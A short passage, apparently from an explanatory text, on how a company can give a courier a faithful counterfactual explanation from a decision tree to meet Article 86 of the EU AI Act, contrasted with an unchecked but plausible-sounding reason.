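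That is a counterfactual explanation, and the company can get one from the courier's tree, for example that a rating above 4.5 would have led to better jobs. The AI Act is a different law, so courts may read Article 86 differently. But a short answer like this, with the exact trace on file for an auditor, seems the safest way to comply with it. If the company instead gave a plausible reason, such as late deliveries, without checking it against the tree, the courier might spend months delivering on time without getting better jobs.
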